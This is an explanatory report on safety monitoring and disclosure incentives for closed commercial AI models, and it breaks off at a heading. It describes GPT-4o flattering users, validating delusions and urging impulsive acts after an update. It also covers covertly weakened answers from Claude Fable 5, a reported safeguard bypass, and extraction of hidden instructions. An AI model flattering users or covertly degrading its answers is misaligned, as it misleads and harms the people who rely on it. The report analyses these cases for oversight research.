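# Independent safety research on closed commercial AI models: incentives, access, and the case for monitoring inside the company

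## Closed models and who can see what

A closed AI model is a model whose weights, the billions of learned numbers that produce its behaviour, stay under the control of the company that trained it. Everyone else uses the model through an interface run by that company. Private users usually use a chat product such as ChatGPT. Businesses more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all closed. Anyone can download and inspect the weights of an open model.

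A provider is the company that develops a closed model and sells or offers access to it. A deployer is a company or public body that uses the provider's model in its own work or product. An outside researcher studies the model without being employed, chosen or directed by the provider. An evaluator assesses a model, or a provider's safety practices, under an agreement with the provider, and an embedded evaluator also places its staff inside the company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists several evaluators, including METR, which measures how much substantial work an AI system can carry out, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals. The British government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

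One company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, develops and hosts its models and runs ChatGPT on them (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*). Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, so its provider and deployer are different companies. Sometimes a third company hosts the model, as Microsoft does for the developer Mistral, and then the host also handles the traffic.

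### One request, step by step

Suppose a housing association uses a closed model to answer questions on its tenants' help page, and a tenant asks about damp in her flat. The association's software adds instructions (quote the repairs policy, never promise compensation), perhaps attaches the tenant's record, and sends everything to the provider. The association and the provider's systems can read all of it, but the tenant sees only her own question.

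When a tenant's message arrives, the provider may insert its own instructions ahead of it, which deployers and researchers normally cannot read. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, API users doing research accepted that the inserted text would stay secret. They asked only for a model version whose behaviour would not change after they published their results.

Filters, or classifiers, screen traffic for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes what happens when one is triggered. The deployer receives a normal response with a refusal code and usually a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". The deployer can also ask for the request to go to another Claude model, and the response then names the model that answered. Anthropic does not publish the routing rules that determine, for each model,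 which substitute handles which kind of refused request. After a conversation moves to a substitute, later turns can go straight to that model for about an hour. The association could see this in the response's technical fields if its software reads them, but the tenant would not know.

Providers can also filter without telling the user. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that detected requests for help with cutting-edge AI development and deliberately weakened the answers. Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that users got a reply with no sign that it had been weakened. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, and said it affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a deployer with 10,000 requests a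 month and an average mix of work would have received about three weakened answers a month. A protest began within hours and centred on the paragraph, not on weakened answers that anyone had noticed. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, and such requests now have their own refusal category.

Once a prompt passes the filters, many current models write out their raw reasoning, or "chain of thought", at length before they answer. The deployer pays for this text but cannot read it. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, states that the reasoning is not visible through the API. OpenAI offers summaries instead, and its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. The full text may still reach the deployer's servers. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the API sends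 an encrypted copy, so the housing association may hold a record of the model's reasoning about its own tenant that it cannot open. Anthropic goes further and can refuse a prompt that asks Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer, and still bill for it.

Finally, the answer goes back, and both OpenAI and the association may keep a copy. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to catch abuse, and these can include prompts, responses and the classifiers' outputs. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. Even then, OpenAI retains images that may show child sexual abuse, and after written notice it can withdraw the arrangement from a customer for particular models while it investigates a severe risk. The association can log whatever privacy law allows. Neither log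 records whether the tenant followed the advice or whether it made her damp problem worse, and the association's repairs desk will probably be the first to find out.

### Who sees what

| | Provider | Deployer | Outside researcher | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No | Only if the agreement grants it |
| Training data | Yes | No | Only what the provider publishes | Usually a description at most |
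| Unreleased versions | Yes | Not as a rule | No | Often, shortly before release |
| Raw reasoning | Yes | A summary, or an encrypted copy | A summary | Sometimes |
| Usage across all customers | Yes, within its retention rules | No | Only published figures | Not as a rule |
| Usage at one deployer | Text for a limited time; under zero retention, only alerts | Everything it chooses to log | Only if the deployer shares it | Only if the provider or deployer shares it |
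| Harm to the final user | What people report to it | Complaints, outcomes, direct contact | Surveys, interviews, public incident records | Much the same as an outside researcher |

No column is complete. The provider's comes closest, and in the first five rows no one else has nearly as much information. But the provider sees the tenant's question as one piece of text among millions. It does not know that the association changed its repairs policy in March, that many tenants on one estate write in a dialect, or that a fluent and courteous answer sent someone to the wrong office. The deployer knows these things or can find them out by asking its staff. Stein and colleagues similarly say that the host can usually supply figures on how much each sector uses a model, while the application's developer knows what a given request was for. They add that users and application developers often expect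 privacy from the host, so a provider may hold text that it has promised not to read closely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the same division and treats information on impacts and incidents as a separate category that someone has to actively collect.

A deployer cannot see what happens at other deployers. If the same fault misdirects tenants at ten other housing associations, each one sees a handful of odd complaints and has no reason to suspect a pattern. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists a lack of shared information about data, model components and incidents among the obstacles to monitoring. The report draws on workshops with some 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies.

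Public disclosure does little to fill the gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the 2025 index used revised indicators and included new companies. The more informative result is that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect.

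### Access levels and snapshots

What a tester can reach depends on the access level. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms over from software security:

- Black-box access lets the tester send inputs to the model and study the outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, for instance the probability the model gave to each word it might have written.
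- White-box access opens the whole model, including the weights and the ability to retrain it.

Each step up in access allows more thorough tests. Casper and colleagues put documents, training data and the provider's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, because a tester could have the weights and still not know what the provider had already found. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines model access and information into three levels, from AL1 (black-box, minimal information) to AL3 (white-box, comprehensive information). The paper also counts time as a limit. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

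These terms are not used consistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but place raw reasoning at the grey-box level, whereas Charnock and colleagues note that black-box testers sometimes get it. A claim that an evaluator had "black-box access" therefore does not establish whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most third-party assessment relies on public information and publicly available products.

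A tester also needs to know which version of a model she tested. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version that a deployer can request by name, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. An alias is a generic name that points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. OpenAI promises not to change a pinned snapshot in ways that affect its outputs, according to documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. That promise does not cover aliases. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a 24 June 2026 update to "chat-latest", an alias for whatever fast model ChatGPT is using. The entry calls "chat-latest" a snapshot, so a deployer should look for a date in the name rather than rely on the word "snapshot".

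Snapshots have two weaknesses: they expire, and a provider can change the filters around a model without changing the model's name. In *Clarification needed*, a developer with a GPT-5 snapshot in live use passes on OpenAI's notice that it and three others from 2025 will shut down on 10 December 2026. OpenAI's list of retirements, *Deprecations*, shows that the company gave six months' warning for some older image models. Anthropic changed its filters after Amazon reported a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier that blocks the technique, sends the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and changes like this one are part of the reason.

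### What makes a safety problem subtle

A subtle safety problem is a harmful tendency that standard tests can miss because it is rare, confined to certain contexts or visible only in aggregate. Four cases illustrate the limits of this definition.

A published method for extracting forbidden answers is a safety problem, possibly a grave one, but it is easy to observe. Anyone can repeat the method, and the provider can measure how well a fix works. Because the Amazon report described a specific technique, Anthropic could test its new classifier against it and state that the classifier stopped it in over 99% of cases.

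A service outage does not meet the definition either. It may do real damage, for example in a hospital that relies on the model, but the model has shown no harmful tendency. It has stopped answering, and everyone notices within minutes. Rao and colleagues likewise distinguish "operational" monitoring, which checks whether the service is running consistently, from monitoring whether the system still works as intended.

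Suppose an update makes a model flatter its users a little more. Any single answer looks fine, perhaps better than before, so the change appears only when someone compares many answers from before and after the update. The harm falls on users whose bad plans the model praises. This is a subtle safety problem, and Rao and colleagues include sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) among the faults that have surfaced after release. They observe that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs.

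The last case is a refusal rate two percentage points higher for one dialect. Suppose the model refuses 3% of questions in standard English and 5% of the same questions in the dialect. With 100 test questions in each form, a tester should expect three refusals in standard English and five in the dialect, a gap that could easily arise by chance. She would need about 1,500 in each form for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test has to use the same questions in both forms because, if dialect speakers ask about more sensitive subjects, the raw refusal rates will differ even though the model treats everyone alike. Whether the gap is harmful also depends on what people were asking for. In a game it is an irritation, but on the housing association's help page it is harmful because one group of tenants gets less help with repairs.

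### Two places to watch from

Company-internal monitoring means testing and watching a model inside a company, using that company's own tasks and logs. In provider-side monitoring, the developer watches the model across its customers. In deployer-side monitoring, an organization that uses the model, such as the housing association, watches its own traffic. The provider has enough requests to detect a two-point gap quickly if it thinks to sort them by dialect and still has the text. The deployer has far fewer requests, but it can tell a harmful refusal from a sensible one.

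Privacy rules widen the gap between what a provider and its deployers can see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks show up only across many interactions. Those risks are hard to detect when the provider has promised not to keep any of the interactions. OpenAI's solution, Private Safety Processing, lets automated systems look for patterns in content that the customer stores or holds the encryption keys to. OpenAI learns an alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and investigates it, so OpenAI depends on the customer for the facts of the case. The system looks for misuse and for agents that overstep their instructions, so it would not flag a small rise in flattery.

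Each company therefore sees a different half of what is needed to find a subtle safety problem, and researchers and evaluators see only what the companies allow. Finding a problem also costs money, and reporting it can cost much more. Who has both the means and the motive to find and report such problems?

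## Why a provider may stay silent about a subtle safety problem

The provider has the best chance of finding a subtle safety problem, and it decides whether anyone else hears about it. In the dialect gap example, the model refuses repair questions slightly more often in a dialect than in standard English, but the provider's safety documents do not mention dialects. The housing association can explain that silence in at least four ways.

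### Four kinds of silence

The provider may never have looked. It has the traffic, but nobody sorted the refusals by dialect.

The provider may have looked for the problem and missed it. An engineer who ran only 100 questions in each form would probably have attributed the difference to noise.

A provider may know about the problem and keep quiet because the news would drive customers away. Or it may have a reason that a fair-minded outsider would accept, such as that the details would help attackers, expose customers or give away trade secrets.

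These cases leave different records inside the company, which the association does not show. A provider that never looked for the problem has no test on file, while one that looked and missed it has a test with a wrong conclusion. If staff knew about the problem, a message or ticket will usually show who decided to keep quiet and why.

It can also be hard to distinguish withholding a problem from not looking for it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) describes a homeowner who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. If she hired a surveyor, the law would require her to show buyers the report. In the paper's model, when buyers could use bad news to make repairs, the owners of the worst houses skip the survey and sell alongside better houses that are also unsurveyed. A provider that suspects a dialect gap and decides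 not to test for it is in the same position, and its files would show only that it did not run the test.

### The case for holding back

Providers have better reasons for silence than avoiding embarrassment. One is that disclosure can help attackers. As in computer security, a description of how to bypass a safeguard is also a set of instructions, and even saying that a particular filter is weak shows attackers where to look. Nobody outside the provider can repair a closed model, so a bypass published before the fix leaves every deployer exposed and able to do little except switch the product off. But the provider can fix a hosted model for all its customers at once, without waiting for them to install an update, so this reason for silence should not last long.

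A provider may also stay silent to protect privacy. The evidence for a dialect gap consists of users' messages, and quoting a few about damp on one estate might identify the tenants. Naming the deployers with the widest gaps would embarrass housing associations for a fault in the provider's product.

A provider may also stay silent to protect trade secrets, since explaining why a refusal gap exists might require it to reveal what is in its training data or how it tuned its filters. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) explains that managers disclose selectively because they hold a mixture of sensitive and harmless information. The distinction applies here because a rival would learn very little from the size of the gap but could learn a good deal from the explanation.

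The best argument for delay is probably that most early warnings are false. Suppose a provider makes 1,000 comparisons between groups of users, and ten of them involve a real problem. If each test has an 80% chance of catching a real problem and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the provider should expect about 8 real findings and 50 false ones. Publishing all of them would lead deployers to look for faults that do not exist. It would also make a diligent company look worse than a rival that ran no comparisons. Repeating the flagged tests on fresh data would leave about 6 real findings and 2 or 3 false ones, so this argument justifies silence for little longer than the repeat takes.

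For the dialect gap, these reasons mostly justify withholding details. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the model refuses some tenants too often, and the provider could tell deployers the size of the gap without quoting a message or describing a filter. A provider with a defensible reason for withholding details can usually say who may know them now and when everyone else will learn them.

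### The unravelling argument

Economists have a well-known argument that a seller with anything good to report cannot gain by silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know that he has counted them. He may not lie, but he may say nothing, or say only that the box holds at least a certain number.

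Suppose sellers with different boxes all stay silent and buyers pay for the average, 50 apples. The seller with 100 apples loses money this way, so he labels his box. The average among the unlabelled boxes falls slightly, and now the seller with 99 does better with a label. The same reasoning applies to 98, then 97, and so on until only the empty box has no label. Buyers can work this out in advance, so they assume a silent seller's box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three". Economists call this unravelling.

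*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of evidence about a product and can show or hide each one. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman shows that the argument works even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. If it held for AI models, a ban on lying would be enough, without a law forcing providers to disclose.

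Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. If unravelling were happening, the company with the least overlap would publish its figure and the others would have to follow. The five large developers in the sample that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. That is consistent with a market in which buyers do not punish ordinary silence, although some companies may not have measured the overlap well.

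### Where it breaks down

The apple buyer knows there is a number and that the seller knows it, but a deployer shopping for a model may never have thought about dialects, so it doesn't notice that the figure is missing. If buyers treat a silent provider as average, every provider with a below-average result can safely keep quiet.

Even a suspicious buyer cannot tell whether the provider has the figure. Milgrom acknowledges that his result depends on the buyer being able to check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", and nobody outside a provider can check that. Grossman assumes that the seller knows the quality of what he sells.

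Disclosure also has a cost, whereas labelling a box of apples is nearly free. Gilson's *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* summarises 1983 work on this problem by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia. When disclosure is expensive, some sellers stay silent, because their silence may mean bad news or only that disclosure would cost too much. Suppose quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, buyers pay the quality they expect, and disclosure costs 0.1. A seller then discloses only if its quality is above 0.2. The silent sellers average 0.1, so buyers pay them 0.1, which is also what a seller at 0.2 would keep after paying to disclose. Gilson thinks this matters less when one company buys another, because the two sides can sign a confidentiality agreement. A provider could make similar agreements with its large deployers, but small customers and outside researchers would still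 hear nothing.

Many safety claims are hard to verify. Grossman contrasts checkable claims, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box, with uncheckable ones, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model treats dialects equally" is closer to the doctor's claim unless the provider also publishes the questions, the scoring rule and the model snapshot it tested. Wan and colleagues found that companies report many evaluations but often give too little detail to reproduce them.

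Grossman argues that when quality is hard to check, a seller can offer a warranty against something both sides can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will then infer that a seller who offers less than full cover has something to hide. Warranties work poorly for subtle problems because the buyer may not notice them. A tenant who gets an unhelpful refusal does not know that someone else got an answer, and so cannot tell that the model has failed. Grossman also assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of failure, but a deployer's own instructions can make a model refuse more often.

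Buyers also have limited attention. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's results, and the seller reports the best ones. If a provider has 40 results and a deployer reads five, it will see the five best. A rational deployer concludes that the other 35 are no better than the weakest of the five, but it cannot tell which, if any, are terrible. Milgrom also treats every result as a measure of the same underlying quality, whereas a landlord cannot infer how a model handles dialects from its good score on chemical weapons.

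*Strategic Information Disclosure*, by Hotz and Xiao, shows that when buyers care about different things, a firm may stay silent even if disclosure is free, because information about several attributes can make buyers more sensitive to price. All these economic models also assume that the buyer bears the harm. But suppose an AI model gives worse answers to tenants who speak some dialects, and the landlord who buys it bears little of the harm. The landlord may not pay much less for that model, in which case the provider with the fairest model gains little by proving its fairness.

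### A worked example

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. The answer associated with his paper is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information to release. The same uncertainty can allow a provider to stay silent about a subtle safety problem.

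Suppose the quality of a provider's model in some respect, such as how equally it treats dialects, is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The provider knows this number with probability p. If it knows the number, it can prove it for free, but if it doesn't, it can't prove that it doesn't know. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. A provider that doesn't know its quality has to stay silent. Providers of this kind make up a share 1 − p of the total, and their average quality is 1/2.
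2. A provider that knows its quality speaks only if the number is higher than what buyers assume about a silent provider. Call that assumed value t.
3. The providers that know and stay silent therefore make up a share p × t of the total, and their average quality is t/2.
4. Buyers' assumption has to be right on average, so t must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t]

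Multiplying out gives p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that the provider knows (p) | Threshold for silence (t) | Share of all providers that are silent | Share of silent providers that know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the unravelling argument works again. At p = 0.5, a provider that knows its quality stays silent if that quality is below 0.41. Buyers treat even a silent provider with a quality of zero as if its quality were 0.41, because they cannot distinguish it from providers that never looked. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the same kind of condition to dangerous products and say that firms with bad news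 "ride on the coattails" of uninformed ones.

Subtle problems belong near the top of the table. Buyers can assume that every large provider has checked whether its model will explain how to make a nerve agent, so p is close to 1 and a missing result would look terrible. Few buyers would assume that a provider has compared refusals across dialects, since it could have made thousands of similar comparisons. Weak tests also make it easier to stay silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. When the test shows low quality, the seller says nothing, and buyers cannot distinguish this from an inconclusive test. A provider that ran 100 questions in each dialect would often get an inconclusive result, so buyers could believe that explanation for any provider's silence, even when the provider had found a problem.

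The table also shows that silence doesn't always mean concealment. At p = 0.1, only one silent provider in twenty is concealing the problem, and the rest don't know about it. When p is that low, the larger worry is that nobody is looking for such problems.

But buyers can be wrong about p. Suppose they think one provider in ten has checked, when nine in ten have. Providers that have checked will then conceal any result below 0.49, as in the first row, and more than two-fifths of all providers will be concealing one. Buyers will assume that silent providers average 0.49, when the true average is about 0.29. This could easily happen with closed models, since a provider can greatly expand its internal monitoring without outsiders noticing.

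### Whether to find out at all

So far p has been fixed, but providers choose how much to test. Polinsky and Shavell ask how a duty to disclose changes that choice. A test is worth less to a firm that must publish bad results than to one that may withhold them, so fewer firms test under a duty. Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing still has some value under a duty, because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price.

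They also find that either rule can be better for society. In a small example based on their assumptions, a product causes each buyer harm worth either 0 or 4, with equal odds. A single firm sells it, has no production costs, and is not liable for the harm. If the product were harmless, sales would fall by one unit for each unit increase in price and reach zero at a price of 10.

- If the firm doesn't test and buyers know only the odds, it earns 16.
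- If it tests and must publish, it earns 25 or 9, which averages 17. The test is worth 1 to the firm.
- If it may stay silent and buyers know that it could easily have tested, they take silence as proof of harm. A silent firm earns 9, and the test is worth 8.
- Buyers and the firm together gain 1.5 when everyone learns the result.

A firm under a duty to disclose will skip the test when it costs 1.2, even though it is worth doing at that cost. If the firm is free to stay silent, it will run the test even at a cost of 4, which is wasteful, to avoid looking harmful.

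That second outcome is close to an earlier finding in Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). In his model, the freedom to stay silent leads sellers to test too much, and requiring them to disclose is desirable. Buyers, however, may need permission to keep quiet about what they find, since otherwise they might not search. So his paper does not support the general claim that disclosure duties for sellers backfire. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that his result for sellers depends on the seller having all the bargaining power and therefore capturing the full benefit of a test. A provider that looks for a dialect gap would not capture the full benefit, because much of it would go to tenants who pay the provider nothing. Polinsky and Shavell's worry about too little testing seems closer to the provider's situation.

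Several conditions weaken or reverse that worry. The most important for AI is that a provider can often fix what it finds. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can't reduce a risk after a test reveals it. Suppose instead that the firm in the example can remove the harm for 3 after finding it. The test is then worth 7.5 to the firm even under a duty to disclose, and the firm will pay for it at either price. A duty to disclose should therefore discourage testing least where repairs are cheap, and most where the provider expects to find something it can't fix.

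The worry also disappears if the law can require the testing itself, but Polinsky and Shavell note that regulators do this only in part. Under American rules, bicycle manufacturers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. A required test for AI models would have the same weakness, because a regulator can specify only problems it has already thought of, and it is least likely to have thought of the subtle ones.

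In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome if a firm is strictly liable, meaning it must compensate every harm in full, because buyers then don't need to know the risk. Under a negligence rule, where a careful firm pays nothing, the original trade-off returns. Firms also have some reason to disclose a risk when buyers can protect themselves. A housing association that knows about the gap can pass refused questions to its staff, which makes the model more useful to it. Polinsky and Shavell still expect firms that aren't strictly liable to conceal sufficiently bad news.

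An AI provider usually knows more about its product than its customers do, even before testing it, and Bar-Gill and Porat show that this matters. When sellers already have suspicions about their products, a duty to disclose can lead the wrong ones to test, because those with good products test to prove it and those with bad products avoid finding out. Bar-Gill and Porat suggest a compromise in which the seller must disclose only after the contract is signed. This preserves more of the incentive to test than a duty to disclose before sale does, and the buyer can still take precautions. The compromise would be less effective for an AI provider whose customers can leave at the end of any month, because disclosing bad news would still lose it sales.

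Enforcing a duty to disclose known problems also requires someone who can establish what the firm knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, because it can demand documents and question people under oath, but that a private auditor cannot.

### What brings the information out

Heavier penalties for silence may not make providers disclose more. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller discloses less often when damages rise or it is more likely to be caught, plausibly because buyers who expect to collect damages will pay a silent seller more.

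Letting buyers learn that a test took place, even without its result, seems to help more. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to find out whether the firm has information. In the worked example with p = 0.5, the threshold for silence drops from 0.41 to 0.30 if buyers have an even chance of discovering that a silent provider knows its quality. A provider that published a dated list of the tests it had run, without the results, would therefore give buyers more reason to take its silence as a bad sign. The list would reveal little about methods and nothing about customers.

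Bad news from someone else can have a stronger effect. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider a case in which investors learn bad news independently and managers then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. Suppose an outside researcher proves that the provider's quality is below 0.5. With p = 0.5, the threshold for publishing falls to about 0.21, so a provider that already knew its quality was 0.3 now gains by publishing. If its results predate the researcher's, publishing them also shows that it knew and had said nothing.

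## What providers have disclosed, and what others found first

According to the economic models, providers will withhold some bad news. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can count what companies publish. Several faults have also become public in enough detail to compare what the provider knew with what it told people at the time.

### The Transparency Index

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest count of what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as the computing power used for the final training run and the existence of a public change log. Wan and colleagues defined each indicator and noted what would satisfy it, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough. Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers collected the information for the other six, including Anthropic.

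IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The middle group (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) averaged 36. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, including everything OpenAI disclosed except a bounty programme for AI flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions, or these companies may use openness to compete with better-known rivals.

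Companies tend to publish test results for both risks and capabilities, with little detail about methods in either case, and only some give outside evaluators access before release. A provider could probably earn every point for risk evaluation without comparing its model's refusals across dialects, because the points depend on whether it publishes an evaluation, not on which risks the evaluation covers.

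The average fell from 58 to about 40 partly because the researchers revised the indicators, added new companies and changed how they collected information. In 2024 they required companies to submit their own reports, and the companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 almost half the companies did not write their own reports, and those that do score considerably higher. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, but Google lost only 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, and changes that small mean little. AI21 Labs is clearer evidence of a retreat, since it published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

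The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company that fully documented a dangerous model would outscore one that published nothing about a safe model. Some indicators cover the disclosure of security incidents and misuse, but none specifically covers whether a company admits faults in its model's ordinary behaviour. We can only learn that by examining particular faults.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

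On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Users complained almost at once. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (VentureBeat, 2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's staff spent two days watching usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they agreed that something was wrong. They edited the model's hidden instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and published a first statement on Tuesday.

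OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some of the company's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages flattery, but no test in the launch process measured it.

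OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. People often like flattery, so this trial was likely to favour a flattering model and could hardly have exposed the fault. The training had the same weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. When the testers' unease conflicted with the users' approval, OpenAI went with the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

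OpenAI acknowledged the fault within four days of completing the rollout, but it had left the update unannounced because it expected the change to be subtle. A researcher comparing ChatGPT's answers from one week to the next would have had no announced date for the change.

Outsiders noticed the flattery but had more trouble explaining it. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions, compared them with the version in use after the rollback, and found changes that could have caused the behaviour. OpenAI had edited the instructions as a stopgap, but it traced the cause to training, which nobody outside the company could examine.

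The flattery was also strong enough for people to notice in a single conversation. A smaller shift would have passed the same tests, and there is little reason to think users would have caught it.

### Degraded answers from Claude

Anthropic had to deal with a much rarer fault that summer, when bugs in the software that serves Claude made its answers worse. The model had not acquired a harmful tendency, so this was not strictly a subtle safety problem. But the fault was rare and patchy, and Anthropic's tests missed it, so the case is a fair guide to how a provider would detect one.

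Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first bug to 5 August, when its systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Two more bugs began on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers made the first bug much more frequent. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

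Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

A simple calculation shows how hard the bug was to detect in its early stage. Suppose that 5% of normal answers are bad, compared with 20% of misrouted ones. (Anthropic didn't publish such figures.) When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of bad answers rises from 5% to 5.12%. A tester would need over half a million answers from before the bug, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the peak, when 16% are misrouted, the share rises to 7.4%, and about 1,600 answers from each period would be enough.

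Anthropic gives several reasons why its own checks failed. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores held up. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day. Anthropic had the evidence in its traffic, but privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

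In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September, but it didn't reverse the change for Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing complaints from that model's users.

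By 9 September, Anthropic had told users on its status page that the misrouting affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests over about a month, with the impact increasing from 29 August (recorded by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025). In a further notice on 12 September, it promised a technical account (*Model output quality*, 2025), which it published on 17 September. There it disclosed that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had received at least one answer from the wrong type of server.

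Both statements can be true. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of hitting the fault, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of hitting it at least once. In practice the harm was more concentrated, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. A programmer who read "a small percentage" on 9 September would probably have concluded that something else was causing their problems. A provider can choose an accurate figure that makes a fault look small, and only the provider has the data to calculate the share of users affected.

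Anthropic also denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the bugs is detailed and plausible, but customers cannot check the denial themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

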